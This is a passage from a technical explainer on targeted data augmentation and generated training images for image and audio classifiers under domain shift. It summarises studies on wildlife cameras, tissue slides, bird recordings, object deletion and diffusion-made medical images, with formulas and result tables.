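| Spurious domain features | The exact trees and rocks | Stain colour | Microphone noise and volume setting |

Habitat helps identify the animals in the photographs because some species are very unlikely to appear in certain places, such as an African elephant in Guatemala. Many of the animals are also too blurred, distant or well hidden to identify without the habitat.

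Stain colour is a spurious feature in tissue slides. Laboratories dye tissue to make the cells visible, and the resulting colours vary between hospitals. In the three training hospitals, patches with tumours also happen to differ in average colour from patches without them. A network can learn to separate the two by colour, but its threshold may be wrong for another hospital.

### How each augmentation works

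For the cameras, Gao and colleagues used cut-and-paste with a restriction on the background:

1. Take a labelled photograph and an outline of the animal in it.
2. List the empty photographs from training cameras that recorded the same species at least once.
3. Choose one of them at random and paste the animal onto it, keeping the label.
4. If the original photograph has no animal, or the list is empty, leave the photograph unchanged.

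The outlines came from existing software that finds animals and traces them. Backgrounds were plentiful because 48,021 of the training photographs contain no animals. The restriction in step 2 roughly preserves the habitat, so an elephant's image moves from one savanna to another but not into a rainforest.

For the slides, the team used stain colour jitter, which other researchers had introduced in 2018. It varies the estimated amount of each dye in the tissue:

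S = −log(x) × M⁻¹

x_new = exp(−(αS + β) × M)

Here x is the colour of a pixel, and the matrix M describes how strongly each dye absorbs red, green and blue light. S is the estimated amount of each dye in the pixel. The method multiplies S by a random number α close to 1, adds a random number β close to 0 and converts the result back into a colour. The full formula also includes a tiny constant to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. The tissue then looks as if another laboratory had dyed it, but the cells keep their shapes.

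The augmentation for birds is similar to the one for cameras:

1. Turn the clip into a spectrogram, an image that shows how loud each pitch is at each moment.
2. Cut out the rectangle that an expert has drawn around the bird's call.
3. Paste it onto the spectrogram of a recording without birds from the same region.
4. Change the colours of the spectrogram at random, to imitate microphones with different volume settings.

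### Results in new places

The measure for slides is ordinary accuracy. For cameras and birds it is macro F1, which suits datasets where some species are much more common than others. For each species,

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

For elephants, precision is the share of the model's "elephant" answers that are right, and recall is the share of actual elephants that the model labels correctly. Macro F1, given here on a scale from 0 to 100, is the average of the F1 scores for each species, so a rare species counts as much as a common one.

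Gao and colleagues compared their augmentations with generic ones and with domain-invariance methods, which train a model to ignore everything that differs between domains. The table shows the results on new cameras, hospitals and microphones.

| Training | Cameras (macro F1) | Slides (accuracy) | Birds (macro F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 30.2 | 65.2% | 27.8 |
| Best domain-invariance method | 30.3 | 73.6% | 29.4 |
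| Best generic augmentation | 33.3 | 75.3% | 31.8 |
| Targeted augmentation | 36.5 | 90.5% | 37.8 |

In all three tasks, targeted augmentation improved the result at least twice as much as the best generic augmentation. In the camera task, it also gave effective robustness, while generic augmentation improved results on new cameras only as much as its gains on familiar ones would predict.

Some generic augmentations made performance worse. CutMix, which replaces a rectangle in one image with part of another, lowered the score on wildlife camera images to 28.4 and accuracy on tissue slides to 60.9%. Gao and colleagues suggest that such methods can distort the object or the useful domain features, for example by mixing cells of different shapes.

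Targeted augmentation nearly closed the gap between familiar and new places only on the tissue slides, where accuracy was 96.7% at the training hospitals and 90.5% elsewhere. The score fell from 50.2 in familiar places to 36.5 in new ones for the wildlife cameras, and from 75.6 to 37.8 for the bird recordings. This is probably because a simple formula can reproduce differences in staining, while landscapes and background sounds differ in many more ways.

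Real recordings from the new microphones would probably have helped more than augmentation. For the bird data, the team trained one model on 365 clips from the three test microphones and another on the much larger set from the original nine. On other clips from the test microphones, the first model scored 51.9 and the second 23.9. Neither used targeted augmentation, and this test covered only part of the usual test set, so 51.9 is not directly comparable with 37.8. But the 28-point difference is much larger than the 10 points that augmentation added.

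The gains were also smaller for a model with broader training. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a large version of CLIP with and without their augmentations. Augmentation raised its score on new cameras from 43.5 to 45.5. On new slides, it raised accuracy from 96.0% to 97.1%, eliminating about a quarter of the errors.

CLIP without targeted augmentation did better in new places than the smaller networks did with it. This fits the idea that broad coverage in pretraining can provide much of the robustness that augmentation does. But CLIP is also a much larger network, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of coverage.

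### Which backgrounds to use

Gao and colleagues tested whether habitat mattered by pasting animals onto any empty background. This scored 34.7 on new cameras, compared with 36.5 when the backgrounds came from cameras that had recorded the species. For birds, pasting calls onto recordings from any region scored 33.7, compared with 37.8 for recordings from the same region.

The unrestricted versions still beat every generic augmentation, so most of the gain came from separating the animal or call from its exact background. Preserving the habitat added the rest. Restricting backgrounds by country instead of by species gave almost the same result on cameras (36.7). An engineer can therefore use species to preserve the habitat without knowing where each camera stands.

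*Improving Out-of-Domain Robustness with Targeted Augmentation in Frequency and Pixel Spaces* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured how cut-and-paste changes the training data. The researchers trained networks to tell two groups of photographs apart, such as zebras at one camera and zebras at another. The more often a network confuses the groups, the more alike they are. The table gives average error rates for a random selection of species and cameras.

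| Training photographs | Error for the same species at different cameras | Error for different species at different cameras |
|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| RandAugment | 22.4% | 13.0% |
| Cut-and-paste | 25.4% | 6.3% |

Without augmentation, the networks could almost always tell two cameras apart, even when both showed the same species. RandAugment made photographs of the same species more alike, but it also made different species harder to tell apart. Cut-and-paste had much less of this second effect.

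The same measure does not explain the result on slides. Wang and colleagues expect accuracy in new domains to rise with two ratios calculated from these error rates. Stain colour jitter lowered both ratios, yet it raised accuracy by 25 points in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

### Why the number of domains matters

A spurious feature can predict the answer by chance when there are few domains. Suppose a training set comes from two savanna cameras that both have a fallen log in view and one forest camera that doesn't. The log then predicts the habitat perfectly, and so helps to predict the species. Adding more photographs from these cameras would not change this, but adding a fourth camera might. With hundreds of such details and only a few cameras, some coincidences are almost certain.

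This effect is behind the proof for linear models by Gao and colleagues. In their model, every domain has a hidden value for each of its features, such as how wooded the place is. These values vary between domains with variance τ². Each example shows them with some error, which has variance σ². The correct answer is

y = β_obj · x_obj + β_robust · μ_robust + random error

where x_obj describes the object and μ_robust contains the hidden values of the useful domain features. The weights β_obj and β_robust set how much each feature counts. Spurious features have no weight in the correct answer.

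The results depend on four more quantities:

- D is the number of training domains.
- p_robust is the number of useful domain features.
- p_dom is the number of all domain features, useful and spurious.
- γ² = τ² ÷ σ² compares the variation between domains with the variation within them.

The excess error is the average squared error on new domains minus that of the best possible linear model. All three results contain the same factor:

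K = τ² × ‖β_robust‖² × γ² ÷ (1 + γ²)

| Augmentation | Excess error on new domains |
|---|---|
| None or generic | At least K × (1 − D ÷ p_dom), if D is smaller than p_dom |
| Targeted | At most K × [1 ÷ D + 2(p_robust + 2) log(4 × D × p_robust) ÷ (D × (1 + γ²r)²)] |
| Domain-invariant | Exactly K |

The bound for targeted augmentation applies if

D > 2(p_robust + 2) log(4 × D × p_robust) ÷ (1 − r)²

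where r can be any number between 0 and 1. A larger r gives a tighter bound but requires more domains.

The bound for no augmentation holds because D domains can differ in at most D independent ways, so some combinations of the p_dom features never vary in training. The model learns nothing about the part of the correct relation that depends on those combinations. On average, that part is a fraction 1 − D/p_dom of the whole.

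The bound for targeted augmentation does not contain p_dom, because the model learns to give the randomised spurious features no weight.

Domain-invariant augmentation also randomises the useful features. The model learns not to use habitat or the fallen log, and its excess error stays at K no matter how many cameras there are.

### A worked example

This example has 5 useful and 500 spurious features, so p_dom = 505, with γ² = 10, D = 200 and r = 0.2. The common factor is K = 10 ÷ 11 ≈ 0.91 in units of τ² × ‖β_robust‖².

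With no augmentation or generic augmentation, the excess error is at least

0.91 × (1 − 200 ÷ 505) ≈ 0.55

For targeted augmentation, the condition requires more than 2 × 7 × log(4,000) ÷ 0.8² ≈ 181 domains, and there are 200. The excess error is then at most

0.91 × [1 ÷ 200 + 2 × 7 × log(4,000) ÷ (200 × 3²)] ≈ 0.06

With domain-invariant augmentation, it is exactly 0.91.

For comparison, the best possible linear model has an error of 0.09 in the same units because its measurements of the useful features are imprecise. Without targeted augmentation, the lower bound would not fall to 0.06 until there were about 470 domains. Making up for not knowing which features are spurious would therefore take more than twice as many cameras.

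The example does not prove that ignoring all domain features is worse than using no augmentation, because 0.55 is only a minimum. In simulations by Gao and colleagues with 5,000 examples, domain-invariant augmentation did better than no augmentation when there were few domains and worse when there were many.

The theory only partly covers the experiments. Even with a single useful feature, the upper bound holds only with at least 29 domains. The camera task has 243 domains, but the bird task has nine (microphones) and the slide task three (hospitals). The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for the slides, where augmentation helped most. In simulations, however, augmentation also helped outside the range where the theory guarantees a benefit.

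### Habitats that no camera recorded

Targeted augmentation leaves the useful domain features unchanged, so it adds no information about them. If there are fewer domains than useful features (D < p_robust), the lower-bound argument applies to the useful features alone, and the excess error is at least K × (1 − D ÷ p_robust). With three domains and the example's five useful features, this is 0.91 × (1 − 3 ÷ 5) ≈ 0.36, even though the augmentation has dealt with every spurious feature.

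If no training camera stood in a desert, there is no desert background to paste. An engineer could use a desert photograph from elsewhere, but it would not show which species live there. Cut-and-paste with the habitat restriction also never places a species in a habitat where no camera recorded it. This might even make a model less reliable when an animal turns up somewhere unusual, such as an elephant escaped from a zoo in Guatemala.

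Gao and colleagues chose not to guard against such cases, which they consider unlikely for wild animals. Their theory assumes that new domains come from the same overall population as the training domains, so it applies to a new camera in a familiar kind of place but not to a habitat absent from the training data. Their experiments do not separate the effect of a new habitat from the general difficulty of new cameras.

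### Deleting objects from photographs

A context missing from the training images is easier to add when it can be made from those images. For example, an engineer who has no photographs of a keyboard alone can edit one of a keyboard beside a monitor to remove the monitor.

Shetty, Schiele and Fritz (2018), in *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk*, first used this idea to measure how much classifiers depend on nearby objects. They erased one object at a time from images in COCO, a set of everyday photographs with outlines of 80 kinds of object, and had a second network fill the hole with plausible background. They did not erase objects that covered 30% or more of the image, because the second network would have had too much to fill in.

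A reliable keyboard classifier should score an image with a keyboard and no monitor higher than one with a monitor and no keyboard. In one example, the image with only the keyboard scored 1.99 and the image with only the monitor scored 4.67. Across all classes, in 34% of cases the classifier scored the image without the object higher than at least one image that still had it. For computer mice, this happened in more than 90% of cases, although the classifier did very well on ordinary photographs of them.

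The researchers then used deletion as an augmentation. They added the edited images to the training set and dropped the label of the deleted object. In a second version, they also penalised the classifier whenever it put such a pair of images in the wrong order:

penalty = max(0, score without the object − lowest score with the object but without one of its neighbours)

To test the method on an absent context, Shetty and colleagues trained classifiers only on photographs with at least two kinds of object. They then tested the classifiers on real photographs with one kind of object and on UnRel, a set of real photographs of objects in unusual situations. The scores below are mean average precision, which is 1 if, for every kind of object, a classifier ranks all the images that contain it above all the images that don't.

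| Training | Objects alone | Unusual situations |
|---|---|---|
| All 39,000 photographs | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 30,000 photographs with several objects | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| The same 30,000, with random deletions | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| The same 30,000, with deletions and the penalty | 0.60 | 0.51 |

Deletion recovered half of the loss on objects alone. In unusual situations, deletion with the penalty did slightly better than training on the full set of real photographs without augmentation.

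The gain was larger in a second task, in which a network labels each pixel as car, road or sidewalk. The score is the overlap between the predicted and true areas divided by their combined area. On images with only one of the three, the network scored 0.670 after training on all the photographs and 0.520 after training only on photographs with at least two. Deletion raised the lower score to 0.646, recovering more than four-fifths of the difference.

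Part of the loss came from having a third fewer photographs, since the score also fell on images with several objects. On those images, deletion raised the score from 0.713 to 0.86, above the 0.797 of a standard network trained on all the photographs. But deletion lowered the score on these images when the network was trained on all the photographs. Shetty and colleagues call the good result on the smaller set surprising and do not explain it, so the exact size of the recovery is uncertain.

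They also tested a network trained on 140 classes, using real street photographs that happened to contain no cars. Deletion raised its score from 0.68 to 0.72 on roads and from 0.40 to 0.46 on sidewalks. On photographs with cars, the score for roads did not change and the score for sidewalks fell from 0.67 to 0.65.

These results are good evidence that augmentation can make up for a context missing from the training set. As with cut-and-paste, the extra information came from the object outlines. However, the results of deletion depend on which objects are removed. When the researchers chose objects at random in the 140-class task, they often removed beds, sofas and mountains. The edited images were poor, and the overall score dropped from 0.377 to 0.320. Favouring small objects raised it to 0.379.

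### Mixing objects and backgrounds

Waterbirds-100 closely resembles the example of a training set with no cows on sand. Its training set shows waterbirds only beside water and landbirds only on land, while its test set also contains the opposite combinations. Wiles and colleagues had not tested this situation.

Setpal and Liu (2026), in *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy*, tested mixing on this dataset and on two harder tasks. They doubled the training set by adding, for each image, a second one that showed the same object against a background from another class. They also tested their own training method, CR-CE, which penalises a network for using the background.

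An ordinary classifier trains with the cross-entropy loss, which one can write as

loss = log Σ_k exp(−o_k − b_k)

Here o_k is how much the object contributes to the network's preference for the correct class over class k, and b_k is how much the background contributes. Both help equally, so a background that points to the correct class lowers the loss. CR-CE changes one term:

loss = log Σ_k exp(−o_k + B_k)

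B_k sums the sizes of the contributions from all parts of the background, whichever class they favour, so any use of the background now raises the loss. Like mixing, the method needs object outlines during training, but rough ones from existing software are good enough.

The harder tasks were ImageNet-BG, a set of ImageNet photographs with replaced backgrounds, and Spawrious, a set of computer-generated pictures of four dog breeds. The Spawrious tests have three levels of difficulty and show breeds in settings where they never appear in the training set. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-50 in unfamiliar contexts.

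| Test | Standard training | Mixing | CR-CE | CR-CE and mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds-100 | 41.7% | 90.6% | 73.3% | 92.6% |
| ImageNet-BG | 74.8% | 72.8% | 75.8% | 73.8% |
| Spawrious, easy | 90.9% | 79.7% | 95.6% | 94.4% |
| Spawrious, medium | 79.5% | 49.2% | 91.3% | 88.0% |
| Spawrious, hard | 81.5% | 43.0% | 87.5% | 77.0% |

On Waterbirds, standard training did worse than guessing, and mixing more than doubled its accuracy. The training photographs showed no birds on the wrong background, so all such examples came from augmentation. But Waterbirds images are made by pasting a bird onto a separate background, so mixing produces almost exactly the kind of image used in the test.

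On the other tasks, mixing made the network worse. Setpal and Liu suggest that varied backgrounds are not enough to make a network ignore the background in larger and more realistic tasks. This could explain a lack of improvement, but not a fall from 81.5% to 43.0%, so the network must have learned something harmful from the composites.

Adding the composites to the training data lowered the score on the hardest Spawrious test by about 10 points under CR-CE, compared with 38 points under standard training. Since CR-CE discourages a network from using the background, much of the damage probably came from the composites' backgrounds, and less from badly cut-out dogs.

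How backgrounds are chosen also matters. With two classes, if the new backgrounds come from the other class, each bird appears equally often on land and beside water. With 1,000 classes, half of an object's images still have its usual background and the other half have backgrounds spread over hundreds of other classes, so the usual background remains a strong clue.

Gao and colleagues also had the advantage of the thousands of empty photographs that wildlife cameras take, while Setpal and Liu took each background from a picture of another dog. The failure on Spawrious is therefore evidence against one simple method and does not contradict the gains on wildlife cameras. It does show that cutting out the object and changing the background is not enough to make an augmentation work.

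### Targeted augmentation without expert knowledge

Outlines, dye formulas and regional recordings take effort to obtain, and other tasks need different ones. Wang and colleagues developed a method that uses the same alteration for every task. It works mainly on the strength of an image's waves, which affects colour and contrast more than the shapes that make an object recognisable. To alter an image x₁, the method takes a second image x₂ from another domain and follows these steps:

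1. Split both images into waves.
2. For some of the frequencies, move the wave strengths of x₁ part of the way towards those of x₂. Keep the alignment of the waves in x₁, and turn the result back into an image x_f.
3. Blend the two original images pixel by pixel, x_p = (1 − λ₁) × x₁ + λ₁ × x₂.
4. Combine the results, x_new = (1 − λ₂) × x_f + λ₂ × x_p.

The new image keeps the label of x₁. The numbers λ₁ and λ₂ control how much of x₂ shows through. If both are large, the original object can become unrecognisable.

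Wang and colleagues added a fourth task, classifying the shapes of galaxies. The model trains on images from one telescope and is tested on images from another. The table compares their method with the same pretrained networks fine-tuned without it.

| Fine-tuning | Cameras (macro F1) | Slides (accuracy) | Birds (macro F1) | Galaxies (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mixing | 31.2 | 91.4% | 30.1 | 49.5% |
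| Pixels only | 29.1 | 69.8% | 32.4 | 50.5% |
| Wave strengths only | 34.2 | 95.3% | 35.1 | 58.5% |
| Both | 36.3 | 96.3% | 38.3 | 62.3% |

The final scores match or exceed the 36.5, 90.5% and 37.8 that Gao and colleagues reported, but the two sets of scores are not directly comparable because Wang and colleagues started from networks with different pretraining. On slides, these networks reached 91.4% before any mixing, which is above the result of stain colour jitter. The improvement within each column is a fairer measure, and it ranges from about 5 points on cameras and slides to almost 13 on galaxies.

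Mixing wave strengths produced most of the improvement, while blending pixels alone worsened performance on the camera and slide images. The method still depends on the prior assumption that domains differ mainly in the strength of the waves, and on suitable values of λ₁ and λ₂. *D-GAP* (2025), a later method of the same kind, adjusts the strength of the alteration according to how sensitive the model is to each frequency.

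The method also needs images from more than one domain. For the wildlife cameras, tissue slides and bird recordings, x₂ came from other domains in the training set. The galaxy training set came from a single telescope, so Wang and colleagues took x₂ from the unlabelled test images. The gain of almost 13 points therefore depended on images from the new telescope, but not on their labels.

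## Training images made by generative models

Cut-and-paste can only put an elephant on backgrounds that someone has photographed. A generative model can produce a picture of an elephant in a desert even if no training image was taken in one. The picture is useful only if it shows both the elephant and the desert accurately, so it matters where the generator's information came from.

Most recent image generators are diffusion models. A diffusion model is trained to remove noise that has been added to images. To make a new picture, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. Text-to-image models such as Stable Diffusion also take a caption, called a prompt, that steers the result.

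### The information argument

A theorem called the data-processing inequality limits what generated images can add. Let W be the facts that a classifier needs, such as what cows look like on sand. Let D be the training set and S a set of images from a generator trained only on D. Apart from random noise, S depends on nothing but D, so

I(W; S) ≤ I(W; D)

Here I(W; S) is the mutual information between W and S, or how much someone could learn about W by studying S. Someone who already has D learns nothing more about W from S. Similarly, someone who writes ten summaries of a book from the book alone can't add facts about its subject, except by guessing correctly.

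A generator's design can build in guesses about images missing from the training set D. For example, a generator that treats an animal and its background as separate parts may be able to produce a cow on sand after training on cows on grass and camels on sand. The picture is accurate if the two parts can be separated in this way, but nothing in D confirms that they can.

Pretraining can add information. If the generator also trained on another collection E, the limit rises to I(W; D, E), the information about W in both collections together. A generator trained on billions of web images can supply cows on beaches because those images cover cows and beaches far better than D does. *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images* (Geng, Hsieh and colleagues, 2024) points out that the same theorem applies to E, so Stable Diffusion's pictures cannot contain more information than the web images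 it trained on.

The theorem limits the information in the data, but a classifier rarely extracts all of it. Suppose a training set has 495 cows on grass, 5 cows on sand, 495 camels on sand and 5 camels on grass. A rule based on the background is right for 990 of the 1,000 images. If a generator trained on this set adds 490 cows on sand and 490 camels on grass, the background rule is right for only 990 of 1,980 images, or 50%. Repeating the ten real exceptions would penalise the background rule just as much, but a network can memorise ten images more easily than hundreds of different ones. The generated images still have to vary in the ways that real cows on sand do.

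### Medical images from a new hospital

Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024), in *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, trained diffusion models on three kinds of medical image. They used these models to generate new images for each diagnosis, sometimes in equal numbers for each sex or hospital, and trained classifiers on the real and generated images together. They then tested the classifiers on images from other places.

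| Task | Training images for the generator | Did it see images from the test location? | Improvement there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours in tissue slides | 302,436 labelled and 1.8 million unlabelled patches from three hospitals | No | 48.5% over no augmentation, 3.2% over colour changes |
| Five conditions in chest X-rays | 201,055 X-rays from one collection | No | 5.2% |
| High-risk skin conditions | Labelled images from the United States, unlabelled ones from all three locations | Yes, without labels | 63.5% |

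The 48.5% improvement in accuracy on tissue slides is relative, and it comes from using generated images and colour changes together. Colour changes alone produced most of it, as expected from the success of stain colour jitter. The generator also trained on 1.8 million unlabelled patches that the other classifiers didn't use, so some of the remaining gain may come from the extra data.

The X-ray result is better evidence that resampling can help under a shift. The generator and the classifier trained on almost the same images, none of which came from the new test collection. Generated images raised the classifier's AUC more on the new collection than on the familiar one. AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random patient with a condition above a random patient without it.

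The largest improvement, 63.5%, was in detecting high-risk skin conditions in Australian images after the researchers had cut the labelled training images of one sex to at most 100. The generator had trained on unlabelled Australian images, so the result doesn't show that a generator can supply a context missing from its own training data.

In a 2023 preprint of the study, Ktena and colleagues also asked three dermatologists to diagnose generated skin images. The dermatologists considered half of the images good enough for a diagnosis. Their first diagnosis was right 56% of the time, compared with 54% for dermatologists diagnosing real images. The labelled set contained fewer than 50 images of melanoma. The researchers suggest that generated images helped partly because they were more typical examples of each condition.

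### How to combine real and generated X-rays

Moroianu, Bluethgen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models*, tested four ways to use generated images. They fine-tuned a version of Stable Diffusion on 68,000 chest X-rays from the MIMIC-CXR collection, then used it to generate 565,154 X-rays with a balanced mix of sexes and ethnic groups. The table shows AUC on MIMIC-CXR and on four outside collections.

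| Test collection | Real only | Generated only | Mixed | Generated, then real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR (familiar) | 0.772 | 0.756 | 0.770 | 0.798 |
| CheXpert | 0.700 | 0.715 | 0.730 | 0.732 |
| NIH | 0.661 | 0.702 | 0.696 | 0.726 |
| PadChest | 0.721 | 0.753 | 0.753 | 0.781 |
| VinDr | 0.641 | 0.635 | 0.641 | 0.683 |

Classifiers trained only on generated X-rays outperformed those trained on the 66,000 real ones in three of the four outside collections. Training on generated images first and real ones afterwards worked best in every collection. Ending with real images may correct some of what a classifier learns from the generator's mistakes, but the experiment did not test this.

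Some of the gain may have come from outside information rather than resampling. Stable Diffusion had already been trained on web images, and the researchers used classifiers pretrained on real X-rays to discard generated images that didn't match the requested age, sex or ethnic group.

After training on generated images, a classifier needed fewer than 10,000 real X-rays to match one trained on all 66,000. This is useful for a hospital that receives the generated images from elsewhere. But the generator had trained on 68,000 real images, so the result doesn't show that 10,000 would have been enough for the whole project.

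The generator also turned 2,452 X-rays of Asian patients into 97,903. This balances the classifier's training set, but the information about Asian patients still comes mainly from the original 2,452 X-rays. Any peculiarity of that small group could appear in thousands of images.

### Classifiers trained entirely on generated photographs

Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Images for Model Training ... for Now*, replaced the ImageNet training photographs with pictures from three text-to-image models: Stable Diffusion, Imagen and Muse. They measured how quickly a classifier's loss L falls as the number of training images D grows. Up to about 4 million images, the loss followed a power law,

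L ∝ (1 ÷ D)^k

where a larger k means a greater benefit from additional images. With k = 0.3, for example, doubling the dataset lowers the loss by about 19%.

On ordinary ImageNet photographs, k was larger for real training images than for generated ones. Training on real images also gave better results on ImageNetV2, whose photographs resemble the originals. But the difference narrowed on the drawings and other renditions in ImageNet-R and the sketches in ImageNet-Sketch, where training on large numbers of images from Muse eventually gave better results than training on real ImageNet photographs.

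This is a clear case of generated images improving robustness to contexts that the real training set mostly lacks. The information argument implies this result when the generator has broader training data. Drawings are rare in ImageNet but common in web collections like the one Stable Diffusion trained on.

Fan and colleagues got the largest gains on renditions and sketches with 80 standard prompts written for CLIP. These include phrases such as "a sketch of a", so some of the generated training images were probably drawings. On ordinary photographs, the same prompts gave worse results than prompts based on captions of real ImageNet images.

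Fan and colleagues also trained CLIP models on web captions, pairing each caption with its real image, a picture from Stable Diffusion, or a random choice between the two. The table gives average accuracy on 15 other datasets.

| Number of captions | Generated images | Real images | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 7.9% | 9.9% | 16.5% |
| 8 million | 27.4% | 41.5% | 45.6% |
| 128 million | 42.9% | 62.3% | 63.4% |
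| 371 million | 48.8% | 65.7% | 66.1% |

Adding generated images raised accuracy by two-thirds with a million captions but made almost no difference with 371 million. This suggests that the generator mostly supplied information from the web images it was trained on. A small real set lacks most of that information, while a very large one already contains much of it.

### Generated images against the generator's own training data

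If a generator's information comes from its training images, a developer could search those images for relevant ones and train on them directly. Geng and colleagues compared the two approaches. They began with a CLIP model trained on LAION-2B, a collection of 2 billion captioned web images on which Stable Diffusion 1.5 had also trained. For each of five classification tasks, they fine-tuned the model on one of two sets:

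- pictures that Stable Diffusion made from captions written by a language model
- real LAION-2B images whose captions named the class, or which CLIP matched to the class name

They removed near-copies of the test images from the retrieved set and kept the 30% of images in each set that best matched their class. To measure the quality of the resulting features, they fitted a simple classifier to the features of each task's own training photographs. The table shows the results for recognising types of aircraft.

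| Images used for fine-tuning | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 64.9% |
| 139,000 generated | 68.7% |
| 500,000 generated | about 72% |
| 15,000 retrieved | about 72% |
| 139,000 retrieved | 82.7% |

On all five tasks, training on retrieved images worked at least as well as training on the same number of generated images. On some tasks, generated images lowered accuracy. Adding them to the 139,000 retrieved aircraft images also made the results worse, so they supplied nothing useful that the retrieved images lacked.

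The CLIP model had already trained on LAION-2B, so the retrieved images contained little that was new to it, but they still raised accuracy by almost 18 points. Selecting relevant examples can help a great deal even when they add little new information. Earlier studies had compared images generated for a specific task with a general collection of real images, so they couldn't separate the benefit of generation from the benefit of selection.

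Geng and colleagues measured accuracy but not robustness. Their method searches existing images, so it can't find, for example, an elephant in a desert if nobody has photographed one. They suggest that generators may be most useful for such combinations and when privacy or ownership prevents access to the original images.

### How generated images go wrong

A generated image can have visible flaws or show the wrong thing. To separate these problems, Geng and colleagues added noise to retrieved photographs and used Stable Diffusion to remove it. The resulting images kept much of the original content but had blurs and other artefacts typical of the generator. Even slight artefacts lowered accuracy on aircraft, while accuracy on ImageNet's broader classes did not fall much until the artefacts were fairly strong.

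Photographs with heavy artefacts were still better training data than pictures generated from scratch, so the content of the generated pictures was also a problem. An Airbus A320 has one engine on each wing, but pictures generated under that name often had a different arrangement. Such a picture would pass as an aeroplane, but it is in effect mislabelled as an A320.

Generated images can also be too similar. Text-to-image models have a guidance scale, which controls how closely an image follows its prompt. Fan and colleagues measured how easily an existing classifier recognised the generated images and how much the images within a class varied. They then trained new classifiers on 1.3 million Stable Diffusion images at each setting.

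| Prompt | Guidance | Recognisability | Diversity | Accuracy on real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class name | 2 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 47.8% |
| Class name | 7.5 | 0.78 | 0.54 | 31.2% |
| Class name and a real photograph's caption | 2 | 0.57 | 0.76 | 55.0% |
| Class name and a real photograph's caption | 7.5 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 40.4% |

Stronger guidance made the images easier to recognise but much worse for training. An image that looks like a perfect example of its class may add little coverage. But diverse images don't help if they show the wrong thing. Fan and colleagues found that extra images helped more for classes where the generated images were recognisable. For classes that Stable Diffusion generated incorrectly, accuracy stayed poor as the dataset grew.

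A generator can also introduce a new spurious feature. Suppose the real photographs show cows on grass and camels on sand, and an engineer adds generated cows on sand. The rule "answer cow if there is grass or a generator artefact" fits the whole training set but fails on a real cow on sand. If the engineer also added generated camels on sand, the rule would fail on the training set, because artefacts would no longer predict the answer.

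### Simulated deer

In *Synthetic Examples Improve Generalization for Rare Classes*, Beery, Liu and colleagues (2019) added computer-rendered deer to a training set of wildlife camera photographs that had only 44 deer among 13,553 images. They used game software to build virtual forests, placed animated deer in them, and varied the pose, lighting and animal model. The information about deer in the rendered images came from the artists who designed the models, so it was not limited to what the 44 photographs showed. Because all the rendered animals were deer, however, a classifier could learn to associate the rendered look with deer.

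The researchers pretrained the classifier on a version of ImageNet without animals, to keep deer out of the pretraining data. They then tested it on photographs from cameras that had supplied no training images.

| Simulated deer | Fall in error on real deer | Rise in error on other animals |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 28% | Less than 0.5% |
| 100,000 | 39% | Less than 0.5% |
| 1.4 million | 88% | 13% |

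The improvement with 1.4 million simulated deer is misleading because the classifier also began to label many other animals as deer. The simulated deer outnumbered the next-largest class, opossums, by more than 500 to 1. With 100,000 or fewer, the classifier recognised deer better with almost no loss of accuracy on other species.

Repeating the 44 real photographs until they were as numerous as the simulated images gave worse results than not repeating them, so the benefit of simulation did not come only from having more deer images. The best result came from combining 50,000 simulated images with 50,000 made by pasting real deer onto other backgrounds. This lowered the error on deer at new cameras by 54%, to 36%.

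Varying the simulated images helped, and adding night scenes made the largest difference. A set of daytime simulations taught the classifier to associate deer with daylight, but more than half of the test photographs of deer were taken at night. Beery and colleagues recommend simulating the same proportion of night images as in the real training set.

The classifier recognised more real deer, even though its internal features placed simulated deer in a separate cluster and it had evidently not learned to treat the two as the same kind of image. A follow-up, *Image-to-Image Translation of Synthetic Samples for Rare Classes* (2021), made the simulated animals look more like real photographs and improved accuracy at both familiar and new locations.

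### Changing the setting with a prompt

A generator can also edit a real photograph, which leaves less of the animal to get wrong. Dunlap, Umino and colleagues (2023), in *Diversify Your Vision Datasets with Automatic Diffusion-Based Augmentation*, developed a method called ALIA that works as follows:

1. A captioning model describes a set of images.
2. A language model, GPT-4, condenses the captions into fewer than ten settings, such as "in a forest in the dark".
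3. Stable Diffusion edits the training photographs to match these settings.
4. Two filters remove failed edits.

Dunlap and colleagues tested ALIA on seven classes from iWildCam, using 6,000 photographs for training and two cameras outside the training set for testing. ALIA raised accuracy from 67.5% to 84.9%. The alternatives, including standard augmentation, images generated from text alone, and about 2,000 real photographs from locations outside the training set, reached 73.0% to 77.6%.

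Edited images surprisingly beat real ones, but ALIA had an advantage because its list of settings came from empty photographs taken at the test locations. Although the classifier did not train on those photographs, they determined which settings the generator produced. The result shows that a generator can fill a known gap, but it is weaker evidence that one can fill gaps nobody has identified.

The gain also varied by task. On a set of 200 bird species, RandAugment did better than ALIA, but only after Dunlap and colleagues reran the experiments. They reported on the project's code page that they had found a bug in how their program saved models. On Waterbirds, according to *A Survey on Data Augmentation in Large Model Era* (2024), ALIA improved class-balanced accuracy by 7% over other augmentations, but real photographs gave the best overall accuracy.

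One of ALIA's filters could remove useful pictures when the training set never shows an animal in a particular context. The filter uses a classifier trained on the original photographs and removes an edited picture if the classifier is very confident, right or wrong. A confident correct answer suggests that the edit changed too little, and a confident wrong answer suggests that it turned the animal into another species. But a classifier that has only learned to recognise backgrounds would confidently call a cow on sand a camel, so the filter would discard the picture even though the training set needs it.

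### Searching for the classifier's mistakes

ALIA chooses its prompts before training and doesn't adjust them. *Controlled Training Data Generation with Diffusion Models* (2024) instead uses the classifier's errors to guide the generator, and reports better results than ALIA with fewer images. However, an error on a generated image doesn't by itself show whether the image or the classifier is wrong.

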